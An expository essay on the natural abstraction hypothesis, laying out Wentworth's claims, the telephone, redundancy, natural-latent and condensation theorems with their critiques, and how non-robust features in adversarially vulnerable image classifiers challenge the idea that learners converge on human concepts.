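# The natural abstraction hypothesis and the status of non-robust features

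## The hypothesis, non-robust features, and the conflict between them

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself has compact summaries, such as "tree" and "temperature", and that a wide variety of cognitive systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, will learn those summaries as concepts. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2021. If he is right, an AI system that learns to predict the world will divide it into concepts much as people do.

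Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog", look like a counterexample to the natural abstraction hypothesis. They rely partly on patterns that people do not notice and that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. These patterns, called non-robust features, predict the category well, and there is reason to think that separately trained classifiers find many of the same ones.

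### Wentworth's three claims

A steel gear in a gearbox contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but someone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The motion of a particular atom doesn't help, because noise in the parts between wipes out its effect before it reaches anything distant. Wentworth calls the information that does reach distant parts the information relevant "far away", and he uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of it. Once an observer knows the summaries of two distant subsystems, the remaining details of one provide no information about the remaining details of the other.

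He split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. For the gear, one dimension is enough.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language. People talk about how far a gear has turned and never about its atoms one by one.
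- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. A neural network that learns to predict the gearbox should end up encoding the rotation angle somewhere inside it.

Convergence concerns internal structure. Two programs can make identical predictions through quite different internal computations, and Wentworth has said that matching predictions alone are not what he means by convergence. He treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. For convergence, he hoped for theorems stating which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, with experiments to find out what the theorems should be.

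Abstractability is the easiest claim to support. Wentworth, in slides published by the Topos Institute, argues that science could not work as it does unless something like abstractability held fairly often. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of variables, from the shape of the runners to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets the same speed every time. This is decent evidence that good summaries exist, at least in physics (the social sciences have a poorer record). It is not yet evidence that there is only one good summary, or that a very different learner would arrive at the one people use.

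### A finer breakdown

In a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner distinguished two ideas that readers tended to conflate. One is a mathematical proposal for defining abstractions, which belongs with the theorems. The other is the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions, which the reviewers divided into four parts.

1. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One observer of the gear may track its angle and another its mass or temperature, but almost nobody tracks the thermal motion of one chosen atom.
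2. The set of abstractions is roughly discrete. An observer could in principle track neither the gear's angular velocity ω nor its temperature T but some blend of them, ω^α·T^β, and by sliding the exponents one gets an endless family of slightly different blends. The claim is that real systems track ω, or T, or both, and leave the blends alone.
3. Most general-purpose systems can learn all of them. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but will form it after seeing a little. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow one exception: a large system may track things in more detail than a human brain can hold.
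4. Humans and machine-learning models both use these abstractions. This does not require people to use every natural abstraction already.

The hypothesis relies on concepts being discrete, because otherwise "the same concept" would have no clear meaning. Wentworth argues for discreteness from language. People usually learn a new word from one or a few examples, but if the possible meanings formed a continuum, picking out the right one would take an astronomical number of examples. One critic replied that concepts should vary continuously with a learner's values, algorithm, senses and surroundings. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that fall into six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will draw the edges slightly differently, and a crude one may group the points into two rows or three columns instead of six clumps, but no algorithm produces something halfway between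 two rows and six clumps. He therefore accepts that each concept has somewhat blurry edges but denies that concepts blend into one another.

The word "most" lets a defender of the hypothesis dismiss any counterexample as an exception, so a fair test must first specify which systems count. Wentworth's working answer is systems that have many interacting parts and were shaped by a local, step-by-step selection process. Evolution and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeated small adjustments, are both such processes. The hypothesis therefore covers image classifiers, and evidence about them is relevant to it.

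### Unique or merely useful

In a 2021 reply to Wentworth's proposal, John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The modest one, the useful abstraction hypothesis, is that low-dimensional summaries exist that are good enough for prediction, and that human concepts are among them. The ambitious one, the unique abstraction hypothesis, is that each phenomenon also has only one natural set of summaries. Maxwell accepted the modest version but thought the ambitious one was probably false, because abstractions differ across languages, cultures and academic fields even though human brains are nearly identical, and rival schools persist within a single science.

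Navigation is a good example for his side, because traditional Polynesian navigators and Western chart users both reach their destinations using different methods. The Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island, off the route, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, used to charts, mistook this reference island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great trouble with the bird's-eye view of a map.

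Wentworth's position falls somewhere between Maxwell's two versions. He holds that the environment determines which abstractions are available, while a learner's needs and experience determine which of them it picks up. On that view, the two traditions of navigation drew different abstractions from the same set. This reply is coherent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a difference in concepts between two learners counts against it only if one could not learn the other's concepts.

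For people who want to interpret or align AI systems, the unique version would mean that a person can recognise a model's internal concepts, and that a goal stated in human terms has a definite counterpart inside the model. If only the useful version holds, the human concepts may be mixed with many others that are just as useful for prediction, and someone has to check which concepts are the human ones.

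### Classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A neural network that classifies images receives each picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The resulting pattern of internal activity is the network's representation of the picture. In the final step, the network multiplies each number in its last internal layer by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to choose the category. Training adjusts the layers and the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on labelled examples.

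An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a neural network misclassifies it. To make one, an attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats, while keeping the total change below a fixed limit. The network may then label a picture of a cat as a dog with high confidence. An alteration computed against one network often also causes errors in another network with a different design and a different sample of training pictures.

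Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. It replaces each training picture with the worst altered version that an attacker can find within the allowed limit, and keeps the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y) over pictures x and labels y, while adversarial training minimises the average of the largest value that L(x+δ, y) reaches over all allowed changes δ. A network that does well under this training cannot rely on features that a small change would make misleading.

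In *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned real patterns in the data. They argued that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label on both training images and new ones, but are imperceptible and easy to disturb. For some years before that, many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional inputs or statistical flukes in the training data.

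### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that takes an input x and returns a number, such as how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one so that different features are comparable. A classifier adds a constant b to a weighted sum of features and takes the sign of the total, which gives C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f·f(x)).

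A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature points toward the correct label, and the condition requires this product to average at least ρ.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[inf over allowed δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ.

Here, "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can force by choosing δ separately for each picture. A robust feature still points to the correct label on average under the worst choices of δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness, but its worst-case average is below zero, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label.

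Suppose, for example, that the two labels are equally common and each picture yields two measurements. The attacker may shift each measurement by at most 0.1.

- Measurement a is +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the label 90% of the time. Let feature A be a itself. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can lower y·A by 0.1, which leaves 0.7, so A is robust.
- Measurement b is faint, +0.05 or −0.05, but matches the sign of the label 95% of the time. Rescaled to variance one, feature B is 20b. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, higher than A's. But a shift of 0.1 in b moves B by 2, so the worst-case average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and B is non-robust.

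If the two measurements err independently, the best classifier follows B whenever A and B disagree, and it is right 95% of the time. Under attack it is never right, because the attacker can flip the sign of B on any picture. Adversarial training drives the weight on B to zero, because any nonzero weight increases the worst-case loss. The resulting classifier uses A alone and is right 90% of the time with or without an attacker, five points below the first classifier's accuracy when there is no attack.

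Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how far the attacker is allowed to shift the measurements. If the limit were only 0.04, B would keep a worst-case average of 0.1 and would qualify as robust. Human judgment enters the definition only through the choice of which changes to allow, and researchers usually allow changes that a person would not notice. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon because features that come from the data are judged by a human standard of robustness.

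"Non-robust" and "invisible to people" are therefore different properties, even if they often go together. A hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray could survive every small change, and so be robust, while a doctor ignores it when making a diagnosis. An inspector might look for a faint crack in a metal part that is non-robust because a small change could erase it.

The definition also has a loophole, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge and credit to Gabriel Goh. Suppose a junk measurement, unrelated to the label but very sensitive to small changes in the input, is added to the robust feature A. The sum is useful because of A and non-robust because of the junk, so it fits the definition even though it contains no fragile signal about the label. If every non-robust feature were of this kind, networks would have learned human-like features with junk added, which would pose little threat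 to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their training experiments rule this out, since networks trained on such features would not have classified ordinary pictures correctly.

### The argument from non-robust features

The conflict with the natural abstraction hypothesis can now take the form of a short argument.

1. Models learn features that predict the label, whether or not people use those features.
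2. Some of the predictive features are invisible to people.
3. Different models, trained separately, learn many of the same invisible features.
4. So models can converge with one another on features that are not human concepts. Convergence could hold while human-compatibility fails.

Ilyas and colleagues assert something close to each of the three premises, though they were not discussing Wentworth's hypothesis. In their view, a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". They do not claim that every adversarial example comes from a predictive feature, but the argument only requires that some do.

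A network can learn invisible patterns as well as tails and ears. It then still contains human concepts, and the useful version of the hypothesis is unaffected. But non-robust features weaken the unique version, along with the four-part breakdown by Chan, Lang and Jenner. If these features count as natural abstractions, then people, as general-purpose learners, should be able to learn them from examples, as they learn what snow is. If they don't count, then networks use a good deal that lies outside the common set. A defender could reply that today's classifiers are too crude to be representative, but that claim needs its own support.

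Different steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is nearly a description of how training works, because the loss rewards features only for being predictive. Mathematical models explain how a highly predictive feature can be fragile, but they cannot establish whether photographs contain such features. The relevant evidence for that comes from experiments that train networks on non-robust features alone. These experiments also address half of premise 2, because they can establish that a fragile pattern predicts the label. Studies of human perception are needed to establish that people cannot perceive the pattern.

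Premise 3 has the most varied evidence. Some of it comes from the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Ilyas and colleagues explain this transfer by shared features, arguing that if the patterns are in the data, networks trained on separate samples of it will tend to find the same ones. Experiments on whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the model test that explanation directly. Other evidence comes from comparing the representations of whole networks. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies more powerful models had more similar representations than weaker ones, as we would expect if models converge. However, EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes work by Maria Brbic's group there that re-examined what the similarity scores in such comparisons mean and found a more complicated picture. Even a high score would not settle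 premise 3, since two networks might represent tails and ears similarly but differ in their invisible features.

Agreement between models also has more than one possible cause. *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but the similarity also depends on both having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. Learned concepts may likewise be similar among learners under similar pressures, but likely to diverge when the architecture or the training changes. The post's main example is the adversarial example, in which a network and a human both recognize a picture of an apple until barely visible noise is added, after which the network classifies it as a toaster and the human still sees an apple. One reader objected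 that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are two sides of one phenomenon, so convergence is still evidence about the world. That seems fair, but it leaves open how much of a given resemblance comes from such laws and how much from structure the learners already share, as sharks and dolphins share a backbone.

*An ontology of representations*, another LessWrong essay, argues that current systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, as filtered by human instruments and theories. For example, people choose which photographs to take and caption them in words they already have. A network trained on such data may get its human concepts from those choices. This is a reason not to read too much into agreement between models and people. It also makes the invisible features more striking, since they appear even in data that people selected and labelled.

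Getting from the premises to the conclusion requires theory and conceptual argument. Wentworth's abstractions are summaries of the information that remains relevant far away after noise has erased the rest, and a pattern that a tiny change can reverse seems unlikely to qualify. If non-robust features fail his test, a defender of the hypothesis can grant all three premises and reply that models have converged on something other than abstractions. That reply requires a criterion that excludes the fragile patterns without simply relying on human taste, and it does not change the fact that networks trained in the ordinary way use them.

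## What the theory of natural abstraction proves and leaves unproved

Identifying natural abstractions without relying on human taste would require a mathematical criterion. Wentworth has worked toward one since at least 2021. He began with proof sketches about infinitely large systems, and later he and David Lorell proved a short theorem that also covers finite ones. The theorem is correct, but it covers much less than the full hypothesis, and Wentworth acknowledges several of the gaps.

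### The telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message consists of a name, which every player repeats correctly, and a "yes" or "no", which each player reverses 10% of the time. The name reaches the end of the line intact, but the "yes" or "no" is right with probability 0.9 after one whisper, 0.55 after ten and 0.506 after twenty, which is close to chance.

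In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) argues that, over a long enough distance, all information behaves like the message in a game of Telephone. It survives only if each step passes it on almost perfectly. He models the line of players as a Markov chain, a sequence of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits by which learning Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀.

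1. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information never falls below zero. A sequence that only falls and has a floor tends to a limit, so far along the chain each step loses almost nothing.
3. Suppose a step loses exactly nothing. In a Markov chain, someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁. If the step also loses nothing, someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more from Mₙ. The two variables must then imply the same probabilities for M₀, which means P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

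The last step gives fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, where fₙ(Mₙ) is the distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ). Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint, and only such constraints carry information without loss.

In a physical system, the "players" are layers of matter or moments in time. A toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through successive layers of air. In a sealed box of gas, the state at each moment is the message passed to the next. Collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules, but the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same. Physicists describe a gas by just these quantities, or by equivalent ones such as temperature and pressure.

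The constraints need to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, throws the original away, and keeps repeating this with each copy. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. By the twentieth generation, a single string has an error of about 4.5σ relative to the original length, but the average over the whole generation has an error of only about σ, and this stays true however many generations follow. Successive averages never match exactly, but the differences between them shrink toward zero.

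Leon Lang, one of the 2023 reviewers, commented under *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics seemed close to tautological. The probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀ are, by definition, enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, and they must eventually settle down because information can't keep being lost forever. Lang also noted that the theorem fixes one thing to predict and follows the information about it outward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one summary of a nearby object would be enough to predict everything far away.

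The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every player in a game of telephone could repeat an entire encyclopedia without error, the chain would satisfy the theorem and the summary would be the whole encyclopedia. Abstractability requires a summary far smaller than the system, and Wentworth relies on experience, not a theorem, to claim that such summaries exist.

### Redundant information

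A year later, Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, proposed a definition that does not depend on which direction counts as "far away". A gear's rotation speed is a good abstraction because any small patch of the metal reveals it, and because anyone who knows it can predict the motion of all the other patches. To turn this idea into a definition, he imagines the following process for a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ:

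1. Pick one variable and throw away its value.
2. Draw a new value for it at random, using the probabilities that the current values of all the other variables imply.
3. Repeat with other variables for a long time.

The redundant information is whatever survives the process from the starting values. In the gear, each variable might list the positions and velocities of the hundred or so atoms in one tiny patch. When the process replaces a patch, the remaining patches still determine the rotation speed, so the new atoms jitter differently but turn at the same overall rate. Eventually the process replaces all the original jitter but leaves the rotation speed unchanged.

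The copies have to be accurate for the information to survive. A coin and a perfect written record of how it landed preserve the result forever, because each can be restored from the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred rounds of restoring each from the other erase almost all trace of the original flip.

Wentworth sketched proofs of two results about systems in which each part interacts directly only with its neighbours. First, given the redundant information, each part still interacts directly only with its neighbours. Second, given the same information, parts that are far enough apart are independent, whichever sequence of layers separates them. The second result recovers his earlier idea of abstractions as summaries of what is relevant far away.

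In a finite system where every combination of values has some probability, the process eventually loses all information about its starting point. Statisticians rely on this loss when they use the same process, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from complicated distributions. Only an infinite system can preserve such information forever, and then the result depends on how one takes the limits of system size and number of rounds. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and N measurements of it, each with error σ. The average of the measurements moves by about σ√(t/N) over t rounds. With 10,000 measurements, that is about 0.1σ in a hundred rounds and 10σ in a million. Wentworth wrote that he dealt with such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along".

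The definition is also too broad. If a system contains every variable exactly twice, all of its information is redundant, however trivial, because each variable can be recovered from its copy. An obvious fix is to resample several variables at once, but that requires a principled way to choose how many.

In the same post, Wentworth judged that abstractability was "now basically proven" for worlds with local physical laws. But he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary, and abstractability is mostly the claim that this dimension is low. When the 2023 review criticized the lack of support for key claims, he agreed that he had been overexcited. He added that intuitions from physics had led him to believe that deterministic constraints are low-dimensional, which may not be true in general.

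### Natural latents

The most rigorous version of the theory concerns latent variables, which are unobserved variables that a model uses to explain observations. The bias of a die, for example, explains its rolls. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent variable Λ natural over the observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: the observed variables are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) is the product of the separate probabilities P(Xᵢ | Λ). Everything the parts have in common passes through Λ.
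- Redundancy: each observed variable alone determines Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows Xᵢ. The approximate version allows a small remainder ε.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from either of two well-separated regions. Given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other, so temperature is approximately a natural latent. A complete list of the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region also meets the mediation condition, because given that list, the other region provides no further information about the first. But the list fails the redundancy condition, because it can't be determined from the other region.

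The main result is that any variable Λ that meets the mediation condition determines any variable Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition. When there are two parts, X₁ and X₂, the redundancy condition means that Λ′ equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. The mediation condition means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so these two functions are also independent given Λ. But the functions are always equal, and two equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant. Λ′ is therefore constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines it.

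Small violations of the conditions cause only small errors in the conclusion. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Wentworth and Lorell's bound then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

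They apply the result to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of how their observations arise. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide part of the world into the same two observed variables, X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a latent variable that meets the mediation condition.

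Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part restates the main result. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

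The theorem proves convergence for agents with very different internal structures, but it assumes that they already make the same predictions. The mediation and redundancy conditions can hold approximately, but the agents' predictions about X₁ and X₂ must match exactly. An image classifier doesn't fit the description of Alice or Bob, because it estimates labels from pixels and has no model of how pictures arise. Even for a system with such a model, the error bounds are averages over the pictures that usually occur. Someone constructing adversarial examples looks for pictures that almost never occur, so two models could satisfy the theorem's conditions with little error and still disagree on those pictures.

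A natural latent may also fail to exist. One example is a pair of fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Every combination of the bits sometimes occurs, so the only variable that can be computed from either bit alone is a constant, and conditioning on a constant does not make the bits independent. Using one of the bits as the latent satisfies the mediation condition but leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent for someone who sees only the other bit. If each half of a system contained a thousand noisy copies of the same hidden bit, either half would be enough to identify the bit, and a good natural latent would exist.

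Bob's latent may not resemble any concept of Alice's, either. If it is a list of every molecule in one region of the gas, then temperature is a function of it, but Bob may never have calculated the temperature or had any use for it. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect systems to represent the natural latent itself. It contains the least information of any variable that meets the mediation condition, so a predictor with limited bandwidth should tend to represent it. It also contains the most information of any variable that meets the redundancy condition, so a system that must cope with the failure of individual inputs should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem about what systems learn.

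### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation derives agreement between agents in a different way. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible, so material that two questions share should go in its own notebook to avoid fetching it twice.

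In the formal theory, the answers are observed variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces the amount of text. Ordinary file compression would squeeze everything into one unreadable block. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes condensation as sorting the information so that a typical question requires only a small part of it.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a small example. A coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The first two words together contain three bits of information: one for the topic and one for each choice of word. There are several ways to store them:

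- Storing each word whole takes two bits per word. A question about the first two words then costs four bits, because the clerk reads the topic twice.
- Storing the topic once, with tags for all three words, lowers the cost to three bits, which is the minimum.
- Storing the topic separately but tagging it only for the second and third words raises the cost to four bits again, because the first word's notebook then needs its own copy.

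Eisenstat proved that two systems of notebooks approximately agree if both come close to the minimum cost for every set of questions. For any group of variables, the notebooks tagged for that whole group, including those with further tags, contain nearly the same information in both systems. A natural latent corresponds to a system with a single shared notebook, so the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Condensation can handle many concepts of different scopes at once, which is closer to how people use concepts.

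Like natural latents, good condensations do not always exist, even approximately. Demski also points out that the theory counts the effort of looking information up but not the effort of computing with it, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is rather artificial. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, asks for less contrived examples than his own sums of dice rolls. He doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene allow the strictest form of condensation. It should be possible to recover the rough shape of a tree without looking at any one branch, but if the branch is large, the rough shape depends on it. This seriously limits condensation as a theory of what image classifiers learn.

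Kirchner has begun testing the cost measure on features taken from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a method that looks for rarely active features came 86% of the way to the best possible score. On a task where the shared concept was one word out of fifty, it scored worse than an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation. These results suggest that the measure detects something about how well a method fits the data. But Kirchner has not yet tested whether two independently trained systems with good scores find the same concepts, which is what matters for convergence.

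### Objections and Wentworth's replies

Redundancy depends on how someone divides a system into variables. If the variables are the velocities of a gear's patches, each one reveals the rotation speed. Someone could instead record the average rotational velocity once and then list how far each patch deviates from it. The same gear's rotation speed would then appear in only one variable and no longer be redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in their 2023 review. Wentworth answered that physics favours one division, because influence passes between neighbouring regions of space and time, and an agent's senses do not deliver mixtures of distant regions. The information that regions share does not depend on how an observer encodes the contents of each region.

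One reviewer remained sceptical because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from that centre, a reasonable but non-local description. Wentworth's reply seems good enough for gears and gases, where regions of space are the obvious parts, but it is less helpful for text. When Kirchner used word positions as the variables, random passages from the web showed no measurable shared concepts, presumably because a passage's topic is not tied to its third or seventh word.

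Wentworth agreed with the reviewers that a theory of infinite systems was not enough, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. Natural latents largely answer this objection, because their error bounds, which are in bits, apply to finite systems. The bounds get worse as the number of observed variables grows, but grouping the variables often helps. One roll of a biased die gives little information about its bias, but the first 500 and last 500 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the two halves as two variables.

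It is harder to get from shared information to separate concepts. Every patch of a gear reveals the gear's angular velocity ω and temperature T, so the pair (ω, T) can serve as a natural latent over the patches. So can the pair (ωT, T), because each pair can be calculated from the other. The discreteness claim requires that agents avoid blends such as ωT, but the theorem does not establish this because it treats the two pairs as equivalent.

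Comparing different groups of parts helps somewhat. Two meshed gears have linked rotations but may have different temperatures, so they share only the rotation. Condensation applies this idea systematically by giving each piece of information a scope. But its agreement theorem only matches the information at a given scope together with everything of wider scope, so an agent could still store one gear's temperature blended with the rotation. Wentworth accepted that his results had not addressed how a mind encodes abstractions, and said in 2023 that this question had become his main work.

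Some ordinary concepts fit the definitions badly. One reader of the 2023 review gave the example of the number three, which describes a rug, a sweater and a bottle on a bedroom floor but can't be learned by examining the rug alone. A defender of the hypothesis could look for redundancy across many groups of three things, but it is not obvious why those groups would be the right parts to compare.

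The reviewers also found it worrying that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. His attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, had basically failed. A version for an image-generating network had worked quite well, but he had not written up either. He replied that he ran experiments to guide his own thinking, not to produce a defensible proof, and that he was still unsure of the details that would determine what to measure.

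Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched a test of the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A researcher would fit a probability model to the images and then search for the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent. If the theory works, this variable should encode which digit an image shows and the style of the handwriting. They foresaw a difficulty relevant to non-robust features, which is that the fitted model would have its own adversarial examples, images that do not look like digits but to which it assigns high probability. Redundancy under the model might then differ from redundancy in the actual images.

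Another reader objected that a claim about what all minds learn should include an account of how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn a given abstraction. None of the theorems includes one. The natural latents theorem applies only once both agents make the same predictions, and long before then a learner might settle on a feature that is easier to learn. Wentworth and Lorell's remarks on bandwidth are a start, but they concern what a finished predictor would store, not how it would learn it.

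Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, was harsher in 2023. He credited Wentworth with fine intuitions and a vision for solving the whole alignment problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming whenever he looked at them closely. His criticism seems fair for the telephone theorem and for the claim that abstractability was basically proven, but less fair for the 2025 theorem, which has an exact statement and a complete proof, although much of its strength comes from its assumptions.

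### Which claims have theorems

On abstractability, the telephone theorem proves that information about a distant thing settles into a stable form. The claim that this form is small still rests on observation of the physical world, not on proof.

The theorems about convergence are conditional. Agents who make the same predictions about the same parts of the world can translate one another's natural latents, if any exist, and agents who condense well roughly agree on what their concepts contain. It remains a matter of intuition that most things people have words for correspond to natural latents, that a trained network will store them in a usable form, and that its training will find them. No theorem yields a discrete set of concepts or shows that a general-purpose learner can acquire all of them.

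No theorem establishes human-compatibility, and mathematics alone could not prove it, because it is a claim about which concepts people use. Someone has to check those concepts against the conditions. Temperature meets them, at least for an idealised gas. "Cat" is a harder case, because the parts of a photograph share lighting, pose and style as well as the animal.

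## Mathematical models in which a predictive feature is fragile

Researchers can use simple mathematical models to check whether a fragile pattern can also be information that many parts of a system share. The inputs in these models come from a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how well a feature predicts the label and how small a change to the input reverses that prediction.

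### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a matrix giving the inputs' spread around their mean in each direction. The classifier estimates μ and Σ from examples, then picks the label that makes x more probable, sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

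The factor Σ⁻¹ divides each direction by its variance, so the classifier measures distance in units of the data's spread. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's limit is set in Euclidean distance, which counts a change of a given length equally in every direction.

Suppose x has two independent coordinates. The first has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. The first alone gives the right label 84% of the time and the second alone 98%, so the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 20. In the second coordinate, the two labels' means are four standard deviations apart, which makes the labels easy to distinguish, but the distance between the means is only 0.4, so an attacker can shift an input from one to the other with a small change.

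Theorem 1 in the paper puts a number on the mismatch. The attacker chooses a change δ to raise the loss as much as possible, minus a penalty of C times the squared length of δ. (The theorem is written with the plain length, but the proof uses the square.) Leaving constant factors aside, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d.

Here I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A direction with variance σ contributes (Cσ/(Cσ − 1))² − 1, where C must be large enough that Cσ exceeds 1 in every direction. This contribution is close to zero when σ is large and grows without limit as Cσ approaches 1. With C = 10, two directions of variance 1 add 0.47 to the loss, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 add 3.12, nearly all of it from the direction with variance 0.2. For a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when every direction has the same variance,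 because the two measures of distance then differ only by a constant factor.

Ilyas and colleagues equate this mismatch with the existence of non-robust features. This claim is slightly too strong, because μ does not appear in the formula. A narrow direction adds just as much to the loss when both labels have the same mean along it, even though it then doesn't help predict the label. A non-robust feature requires a direction that is narrow and also separates the labels, like the second coordinate in the example.

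### What adversarial training does to the covariance

Under adversarial training, the classifier still learns the true means, but it learns a distorted covariance:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²).

The number λ falls as the attacker's limit rises. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for small limits and for a slight relaxation of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. The formula blends the data's covariance with the identity matrix, which represents Euclidean distance, so the directions with the least variance change most in proportion. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 10 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.29. The first variance rises from 1 to 1.19 and the second from 0.01 to 0.137, so the classifier treats the second coordinate as far noisier than it is. The second weight falls from 20 times the first to 1.7 times, and accuracy without an attack falls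 from 98.7% to about 91%.

The same distortion affects the classifier's gradient, which points in the direction of change that raises its score fastest. For pictures, the line between the two means is the difference between the average pictures of the two categories, which a person could recognise. In the example, adversarial training shrinks the angle between the gradient and this line from 76 to 49 degrees. Theorem 3 shows that the cosine of the angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ) in the worst case over all possible means, where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. Adversarial training lowers κ, here from 100 to 8.7.

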